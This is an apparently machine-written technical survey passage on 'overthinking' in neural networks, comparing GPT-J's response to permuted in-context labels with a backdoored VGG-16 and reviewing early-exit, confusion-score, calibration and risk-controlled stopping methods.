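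A model can also answer correctly and then switch to a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by replying to correct answers with only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the top ten heads driving the change of answer were also among the top ten that carry a stated opinion. Probes found the original correct answer in the output of several of the heads driving the change, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. Of the misleading prompts discussed here, this one comes closest to what "overthinking" suggests, although the correct answer was already written in the conversation.

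Attention heads are also a common explanation for how a model behaves when its input contradicts what it learned in training. In models that process pictures and text, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) attributes the outcome to a small set of heads in the upper layers, with attention favouring the picture and the feed-forward blocks favouring stored knowledge. But a head's role may not be fixed. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that half of the heads that most favoured the context in one type of conflict favoured stored knowledge in another. The tests of the five GPT-J heads covered three kinds of false labelling, but only in few-shot classification.

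### Comparison with image classifiers

The table compares GPT-J with the two versions of VGG-16 that Kaya and colleagues studied, an ordinary one and one with a backdoor.

| | Ordinary VGG-16 | Backdoored VGG-16 | GPT-J with permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the later layers add | Perhaps finer detail from the same picture | A response to the white square | Labels from other examples in the prompt |
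| Wrong answers | Vary from picture to picture | Nearly always "dog" | Often the label that the prompt gives to that class |
| Accuracy after its peak | Almost level | Collapses | Drops by about 10 points |
| Source of the error | Unknown, partly ordinary disagreement | The weights | The prompt |
| Evidence for the cause | Heat maps of selected pictures | The attacker's design | Removal of heads |

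Fine detail and false labels are different kinds of input. The top of a banana is part of the picture the network has to classify, and such detail probably helps on many other pictures. The label on an earlier example contains no information about the new one unless the examples follow a rule.

The wrong answers also differ. The classifier errors that Kaya and colleagues give as examples, such as a banana labelled "ice cream", seem to come from a resemblance between two objects. GPT-J's errors follow the prompt, since false demonstrations roughly double how often it gives the permuted label.

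To follow the permutation, a model must also recognise the true class to some extent. If the prompt labels every vegetable a sport, a model can apply this pattern to "beet" only by treating the beet as similar to the earlier vegetables. False induction heads do this by definition, since their score measures whether they pick out same-class examples. The model therefore still uses the information needed for the right answer when it gives the wrong one. A backdoored image network, by contrast, can label a horse "dog" without recognising the horse.

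An ordinary VGG-16 loses correct answers a few at a time across all six exits, and newly correct answers offset most of the losses, so there is no depth at which it turns from mostly right to mostly wrong. GPT-J has a clear turning point, although the readout may make it look sharper than it is.

The backdoored VGG-16 is the closest precedent for overthinking in GPT-J. Its wrong answers appear over a few late exits and point to a particular label, and it is far more accurate at a single middle layer than at its final layer. A white square in the input triggers the error in VGG-16, and a series of false labels triggers it in GPT-J. Both networks do well without these triggers.

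However, the white square is connected with dogs only through the weights, where the attacker put the connection, so a backdoored network will answer "dog" to images containing the square until somebody retrains it. The false labels in GPT-J's prompt contain the wrong answer, so permuting them differently changes its errors without changing its weights. The backdoor attacker also had to control the training, whereas anyone who writes the prompt can supply false examples.

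Language models can also have faults in their weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared a GPT2-XL that had learned conflicting facts in training with one that had not. Uncertainty about the next token fell similarly in both models through the middle layers and diverged only at layer 40 of 48. The paper takes this to mean that the model settles on a prediction early and encounters the conflicting knowledge in its last layers. As in the backdoored network, the effect appears late but originates in the weights. However, the paper measured uncertainty, so the result does not show that a right answer turned into a wrong one.

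### Is following the false labels a mistake?

A prompt with permuted labels contains a consistent rule. If 40 examples all label sports stories "Business", a model that labels the next sports story "Business" may have learned the task the examples define. On this view, the late layers work correctly, and the middle layers score higher only because the scoring uses the original labels.

Halawi and colleagues respond with their experiment on film reviews. If the model had only learned a new use of the labels, the middle layers should have given the same results with "A" and "B" as with "Positive" and "Negative". But with "A" and "B", those layers did no better than guessing, so they conclude that the truth of the labels matters.

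This shows that the middle-layer answer draws on the ordinary meaning of "positive", but not that departing from that meaning is an error. When the labels are "A" and "B", calling good reviews "B" is as valid as calling them "A", so a final layer that follows the prompt's convention is correct. Whether following the convention is a mistake when the labels are English words depends on what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

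Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied almost the same behaviour and counted it as success. Their prompts contain sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and end with "3+3=", where the intended answer is 7. With 16 examples, Gemma-2-9B gave the intended answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those the same heads give on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference.

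Ye and colleagues propose that the early layers first compute the ordinary sum and the six heads then supply the "+1". Each head contributes a part. For example, one promotes the next number up, and another promotes every digit above the original. In Llama-2-7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31 of 32. The six Gemma heads also help with a version of MMLU where every example gives the letter after the correct one, which is very close to a permuted label. If the sums were scored by the usual rules of arithmetic, adding the 1 would count as destructive overthinking.

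| Prompt | Answer from ordinary knowledge | Answer from the prompt's pattern | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports stories labelled "Business" | Sports | Business | Sports |
| 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3= | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The best argument on the other side comes from random labels. They give the model no rule to learn, yet they also lower GPT-J's accuracy, and a middle layer still does better than the last one. Here the late layers seem to pass on noise. GPT-J doesn't learn the permuted rule very well either. If it had fully adopted that rule, it would score close to 0% by the original labels, but it scores about at chance, so its final answers are poor by either set of labels. Newer models could be different, since Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 are nearly perfect at the altered sums after eight examples.

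The intended task is also sometimes clear. Halawi and colleagues mention an inexperienced programmer who always uses the wrong name for a method, and Wynn and colleagues describe a nurse who accidentally marks a non-urgent case as urgent. Neither wants the model to copy the mistake. Wynn and colleagues treat context as harmful if the model does worse with it than without it. That standard is workable for a system with one known purpose, but someone still has to decide which answers are right. By that standard, the examples of altered addition are harmful if the user wants arithmetic and helpful if they want the pattern.

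This dispute mostly doesn't arise for image classifiers, because the training labels fix the task in advance and the input can't redefine it. The backdoored network is a partial exception, since its training labels make "dog" the right answer for a picture with a white square.

### True demonstrations

When every demonstration is correct, a language model has no false labels to copy, so any cause of overthinking that it shares with image classifiers is more likely to show up in this setting. With true labels, removing the late heads changes accuracy by −1.1 points in GPT-J, −0.1 in GPT2-XL and −0.8 in GPT-NeoX. All three changes are within the error, and none suggests that late heads do harm.

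Halawi and colleagues suspect a mismatch between pretraining and classification. Uselis and Oh may have found a parallel in image networks, where an earlier layer often works better than the last one on images that differ from the training data. If the two effects have the same cause, a language model's middle layers should have their largest advantage on the tasks least like ordinary text, even in prompts without demonstrations.

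For now, the effect to explain is small, since the chosen middle layers are on average about as accurate as the full models. Kaya and colleagues describe depth as a trade-off in which more complex features improve accuracy until the destructive effect starts to outweigh the improvement. The similar average accuracy could come from such a balance, with each late layer correcting about as many answers as it spoils, or from late layers changing very few answers.

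Counting the answers that change in each direction would distinguish between these possibilities, but a large count would still need to be compared with how often two separately trained copies of the model disagree.

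## Stopping early as a remedy

If a network often has the right answer before its last layer, stopping early could recover some of the accuracy that the later layers lose. For the frozen VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, Kaya and colleagues got 60.4% accuracy with their best confidence threshold, compared with 58.6% without exits. The network's cumulative accuracy is 75%, so the threshold recovered less than 2 of the about 16 percentage points lost.

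### How much accuracy a threshold recovers

The table shows percentage accuracy on Tiny ImageNet for networks that stop at their first sufficiently confident answer. In some columns, average computation is capped at half or three-quarters of the full network's, and the others have no cap.

| Network | Without exits | Frozen, half | Frozen, three-quarters | Frozen, no cap | Joint training, no cap |
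|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 54.0 | 55.1 |
| Wide ResNet-32-4 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| MobileNet | 59.3 | 55.5 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 61.8 |

With no cap, the threshold raised the accuracy of the frozen networks by 0.9 points on average, with average gains of 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Cumulative accuracy exceeds final accuracy by 14, 13 and 4 points on the three datasets, so the threshold closes at most about a tenth of the gap. Zero Time Waste, which combines the answers of several exits, gained roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much on the two harder datasets, but it used larger exits.

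Even these gains may be slightly overstated. Kaya and colleagues used unlabelled images to find thresholds that meet a cap on computation, but finding the most accurate threshold requires labels. If they searched for it on the test images, the figures without a cap are the best results from the many thresholds they tried.

They also state that early exits raise accuracy by up to 8%. This seems to be a relative gain, since a rise from 58.6% to 63.4% is 4.8 points, or about 8%. Most of the gain comes from joint training. Exit 6 of the jointly trained VGG-16 is 63.1% accurate by itself, so stopping at different exits adds only 0.3 points.

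The threshold recovers so few lost answers because their average confidence is only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers. VGG-16's wrong final answers have an average confidence of 0.71. A threshold of 0.8 therefore excludes both a typical lost answer and a typical wrong final one. The rule then returns the most confident answer from any classifier, which is usually the wrong one.

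A threshold below 0.3 would catch more of the lost answers, but it would also stop the network early on many images that the later layers classify correctly. The layers after VGG-16's first exit turn a correct answer wrong on 3% of the images and correct a wrong one on 38%. Stopping at that exit helps only if the rule can separate the 3% from the 38%, and confidence separates them poorly. The backdoored VGG-16 is an exception because its correct internal answers had high confidence.

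### Savings in computation

Early exits are better at reducing the wasteful effect. If every image stopped at its first correct answer, the four networks would save an average of 73% of their computation on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100 and 40% on Tiny ImageNet. Stopping at a threshold gets part of these savings without needing the labels.

VGG-16 and MobileNet, with joint training and half the computation, were more accurate than the original networks on both CIFAR datasets. The two residual networks were 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points less accurate than their originals. On Tiny ImageNet, three of the four networks beat their originals with three-quarters of the computation. Part of this success comes from joint training, which raises accuracy and so leaves room to stop early.

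Among the frozen networks, VGG-16 and MobileNet stayed within 0.2 points of their original accuracy, or exceeded it, on all three datasets while using three-quarters of the computation. The residual networks lost between 0.5 and 4.7 points.

Kaya and colleagues also report saving up to 75% of computation with no loss of accuracy. However, none of the networks in their results kept its original accuracy with a quarter of the computation. The closest was the jointly trained MobileNet on CIFAR-10, which reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 90.8% originally.

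### The confusion score

Since the threshold misses most lost answers, Kaya and colleagues proposed a second signal that warns of a probable error. The confusion score adds up how far the final classifier's probabilities are from those of each internal classifier:

confusion(x) = Σ over exits i of Σ over classes j of |p(final, j) − p(i, j)|

Suppose a network has two exits and the classes cat, dog and horse. The first exit gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the final classifier gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The absolute differences between the first exit's probabilities and the final classifier's add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0. For the second exit they add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2, so the total score is 1.2. Kaya and colleagues then subtract the mean score of the training images and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. If the mean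 were 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, the normalised score would be 1.0.

On Tiny ImageNet, the normalised confusion score averaged −0.29 when VGG-16's final answer was correct and 0.71 when it was wrong. Kaya and colleagues compared the score with ordinary confidence by counting the errors that each would miss. Compared with the average correct prediction, 228 of the 4,135 misclassified images (5.5%) had less confusion, while 980 (24%) had more confidence.

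This comparison leaves out false alarms. VGG-16's correct predictions have an average confidence of 0.93, and confidence cannot exceed 1, so most of these predictions probably score above the average. A cutoff at 0.93 would then flag only a minority of them. If confusion scores are spread more evenly, a cutoff at their average would flag about half of the correct predictions. Confusion could therefore miss fewer errors partly because it raises more false alarms. A fairer test would compare how many errors each signal catches when both flag the same share of correct predictions.

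The score also cannot serve as a stopping rule, because computing it requires running every exit and the final classifier. It can show that an answer is doubtful, but not which exit has a better one. Disagreement is also high when the early exits are wrong and the later layers correct them. In VGG-16, this happens far more often than the later layers losing a correct answer.

### Calibration and failure prediction

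Many researchers have tried to improve early exits by calibrating each classifier. In 2026, Kubaty and colleagues showed that this does not reliably help.

Early-exit networks waste computation on images that no exit can classify correctly. A well-calibrated classifier has low confidence on such an image, so the image passes every exit, goes through the whole network and still gets a wrong answer. Kubaty and colleagues propose stopping these images immediately, since further computation doesn't help. With VGG-16, a quarter of the Tiny ImageNet images are of this kind.

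Calibration also describes averages over groups of inputs. If a task has two equally common classes, a classifier that gives each class 50% on every input is calibrated in a weak sense, but a threshold would stop either all of its inputs or none. Kubaty and colleagues prove that calibrated exits improve with depth, on average, if each later exit splits the groups of the earlier exits into finer ones. For example, one exit might give 70% confidence to 100 images and get 70 of them right. A later exit that splits them into 60 images with 95% confidence and 40 with 32.5% is equally well calibrated but more useful for deciding whether to stop. Kubaty and colleagues have no training method that guarantees this structure.

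The usual calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's scores by one number. A 2025 workshop paper, *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, points out that common calibration methods can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose a classifier gives one image the scores 0.6, 0 and −10 and another the scores 1, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.65 and 0.58, so only the first would exit at a threshold of 0.6. Dividing the scores by 0.3 changes the confidences to 0.88 and 0.93, so only the second would exit at a threshold of 0.9.

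Kubaty and colleagues tested the link between calibration and performance by making a calibrated Multi-Scale Dense Network overconfident. The overconfident network was more accurate than the calibrated one for the same amount of computation.

Their alternative, failure prediction, starts from the ideal rule of stopping at an exit if its answer is right or if no later exit would be right either. Applying the rule requires the true label, so they use held-out images to train a small network at each exit to predict whether the rule would stop there. The network's inputs are the five highest class probabilities at the current exit and the probabilities that earlier exits gave to the same classes. An image exits when the predicted probability of stopping exceeds a threshold.

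The table compares stopping early with temperature scaling. The first three columns of figures give accuracy in per cent at a given share of the full computation. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Stopping signal | 25% | 50% | 75% | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Scale Dense Network, CIFAR-100 | Plain confidence | 71.38 | 75.01 | 75.48 | 0.21 |
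| | Calibrated confidence | 71.92 | 75.30 | 75.46 | 0.02 |
| | Failure prediction | 73.27 | 75.66 | 75.58 | 0.15 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | Plain confidence | 39.67 | 71.03 | 80.19 | 0.16 |
| | Calibrated confidence | 39.40 | 72.04 | 80.34 | 0.02 |
| | Failure prediction | 40.18 | 72.45 | 80.41 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | Plain confidence | 33.99 | 62.16 | 76.88 | 0.18 |
| | Calibrated confidence | 33.70 | 62.99 | 77.49 | 0.02 |
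| | Failure prediction | 34.50 | 63.46 | 77.57 | 0.15 |

Calibration nearly eliminated calibration error, but it slightly lowered accuracy on both ImageNet networks at a quarter of the computation. Failure prediction had the highest accuracy in every column, although its outputs were far from calibrated. It beat calibrated confidence by 0.8 to 1.4 points at a quarter of the computation and by only about 0.1 at three-quarters.

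This pattern suggests that the method mainly saves computation on images that no later exit would classify correctly. It seems to recover few correct early answers that later layers would have changed, since recovering them should also raise accuracy when computation is plentiful. However, at three-quarters of the computation, a ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet was still 1.3 points more accurate with the method than with calibration. The ideal rule also continues regardless of whether the right answer is expected at the next exit or only at the last one.

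### Passing hard inputs to an expert

Early exits in text classifiers can be confidently wrong as well as uncertain. *Know What You Don't Know* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) gives the example of the film review "I was really excited about this film, but I was wrong". A fine-tuned BERT classified it as positive with an average confidence of 0.96, so a confidence threshold would not catch the error.

One method adds a second small classifier to every layer to judge whether an input is hard. The training examples labeled hard are the third of the inputs for which the exits gave the true class the lowest average probability. At each layer, an input judged hard goes to an expert, which could be a person or a larger model. Any other input exits if the prediction at that layer is confident enough and continues if it is not.

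Averaged over eight text datasets, the full BERT model was wrong on 10.6% of inputs. With the new classifiers, the network answered 86% of inputs, was wrong on 4.9% of those, and ran 2.05 times as fast. Most of the drop in error comes from declining to answer, since a BERT that ran every layer and declined when its final confidence was low answered 84.2% of inputs and was wrong on 6.3% of those. The speed-up also excludes the work of the expert, which always supplied the correct label in the experiment.

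### A theorem for residual networks

Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, prove that some networks can stop early without losing accuracy on their training images. They treat training as a control problem in which the weights steer the hidden state from layer to layer. Solutions to such problems often reach a good state quickly and stay near it however many steps there are, a pattern known as a "turnpike".

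The theorem covers residual networks, whose layers add to a running state, and makes three assumptions:

- An infinitely deep network of this kind could reduce the training loss at its k-th exit to at most β × ρ^k, with ρ below 1, so the loss would shrink exponentially with depth.
- Training minimises the final loss plus γ times the loss at each exit, as in joint training.
- The trained weights come within δ of the lowest possible total.

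Under these assumptions, the number of exits whose training loss exceeds a level ε is at most

(γβ / (1 − ρ) + β + δ) / (γε)

This number does not depend on the network's depth. Püttschneider and colleagues also show that, at some confidence threshold, every training image stops within a fixed number of exits, or at the end of the network if it has fewer exits, and every image that stops early is classified correctly.

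The bound can be very loose. The experiments used γ = 0.02 for a network with exits at all 54 blocks. If β were 2, ρ were 0.9 and δ were 0, the formula would allow 2.4 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 1,200 exits with a loss above 0.1, so it would not constrain a network with 54. In practice, the networks reached almost 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 30 blocks, much better than such a bound guarantees.

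The guarantee also does not extend to new images. On CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy levelled off with depth much as it did in training, but about 7 points lower. When the network misclassified an image, its confidence in the wrong class rose in later layers, which makes a wrong answer more likely to pass a threshold. If the final classifier is right on nearly every training image, stopping early can correct few errors on those images, so the theorem is mostly about the wasteful effect.

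It does not apply to VGG-16, which has no residual connections, or to frozen networks with exits added afterwards. Joint training also lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, the harder dataset. The 110-layer network reached 58.3% test accuracy with exits at every block and 55.9% with exits at every sixth block. Püttschneider and colleagues compare these with 62.4% from another group's network of the same depth without exits.

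### Fixed and per-input stopping in language models

For language models shown false demonstrations, the simplest remedy is to remove every layer after a chosen one. When Halawi and colleagues did this to GPT-J, accuracy rose by an average of 10.3 points under permuted labels and fell by an average of 1.5 points under true ones. If these averages held in use, the cut would raise overall accuracy as long as more than about one prompt in eight had permuted labels. However, a fixed cut also removes the later layers for prompts where they help.

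Wynn and colleagues decide where to stop separately for each prompt. Their system applies a confidence threshold, λ, to the label probabilities at each allowed layer. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system discards the demonstrations and returns the full model's zero-shot answer. Running the model a second time takes more computation, but the demonstrations cannot influence that answer.

The system can exit only in the second half of the network, from layer 16 onward in a 32-layer model. Wynn and colleagues found that earlier layers are often overconfident in wrong answers and produce very poor text. When they allowed exits at any layer, no confidence threshold let the model stop early without losing performance. They chose the halfway point by experiment and note that other tasks may need a different cutoff.

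Wynn and colleagues' prompts also avoid most of the dispute over whether following false labels is a mistake. The models had memorised many of the datasets, so the researchers replaced the labels with unrelated words. A news prompt might instruct the model to output "river" for world news and "stone" for sport. Even if the demonstrations pair these words with the wrong topics, the instruction makes clear which answer is right.

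### Loss measured against the zero-shot answer

Earlier early-exit methods with statistical guarantees compared an intermediate answer with the full model's answer to the same prompt. This comparison is of little use when false demonstrations have already spoiled the full model's answer. Wynn and colleagues use the zero-shot model as the standard:

context loss = error of the early-exit answer with demonstrations − error of the zero-shot answer

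In a classification task, an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The context loss is therefore 1 if the demonstrations turn a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong. The risk is the average context loss, and the user chooses an acceptable level, ε. With ε = 0.05, a system whose zero-shot accuracy is 80% should be right at least 75% of the time.

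Wynn and colleagues choose the threshold λ with an existing procedure called Learn-then-Test. It uses labelled calibration prompts to test, for each candidate threshold, whether there is enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the risk exceeds ε. They then choose λ from the thresholds that pass. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is set in advance, the average loss on new prompts of the same kind will be at most ε.

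Learn-then-Test needs losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work met this requirement by replacing every negative loss with zero, which ignores the benefit of good demonstrations. Suppose demonstrations spoil 10 answers and correct 20 across 100 prompts. The average context loss is −0.10, but clipping raises it to +0.10, which would fail a limit of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both the loss and the limit by adding 1 and dividing by 2. The limit becomes 0.525 and the average loss 0.45, so the threshold can pass.

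### Results and limits

Wynn and colleagues tested their system on nine tasks with five models. Eight tasks were text classification with demonstrations, using two Llama models and two versions of them trained further to give better intermediate answers. The ninth was SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, for which they used the older T5-Large model. They calibrated most of the systems on an even mix of helpful and harmful context. The risk stayed within the chosen limits across tasks and models, and also when the share of false demonstrations ranged from 5% to 90%.

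Some SQuAD questions have no answer in their passage, but the passage contains a plausible wrong one. On these misleading questions, the system fell back to the zero-shot answer 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.9% on questions that the passage does answer. When the system fell back for a misleading question, the zero-shot answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. The fallback therefore detects misleading passages better than chance, but it improves the answer on only about 2% of the misleading questions, because the system still answers from the passage on 97% of them.

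With ε = 0.05, the system used 53% fewer layers with the rescaled loss than with the clipped one, on average across the classification tasks. No exit comes before layer 16 of 32, so a saving of more than half implies that the clipped version sometimes used more than 32 layers per prompt, presumably because it often ran the model again without demonstrations. The 53% figure therefore overstates the saving relative to an ordinary model.

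A stricter threshold protects better against false demonstrations but can lose some of the benefit of true ones. For some tasks, certain thresholds lose at most 5% of the accuracy gained from true demonstrations and still beat the full model under false ones. For other tasks, every threshold that helps with one kind of prompt hurts with the other.

The guarantee covers only the average over both kinds of prompt, so gains on good prompts can offset losses on bad ones. Suppose half of the prompts contain false demonstrations and lower accuracy by 15 points from zero-shot, while the other half raise it by 10. The average loss is 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.025, which meets a limit of 0.05 even though the loss on prompts with false demonstrations is three times that limit. Wynn and colleagues suggest clipping the loss when harmful prompts matter more than efficiency, but in their tests even the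 clipped version sometimes exceeded the limit when measured only on prompts with false demonstrations.

A system that always ignored the demonstrations would have a context loss of zero, so it would satisfy any positive limit on that loss. The guarantee is useful only if the system also keeps the benefit of good demonstrations, which the limit does not require. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, but an attacker has no reason to write prompts that do. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no strong guarantee for particular worst-case prompts and could give users a false sense of security.
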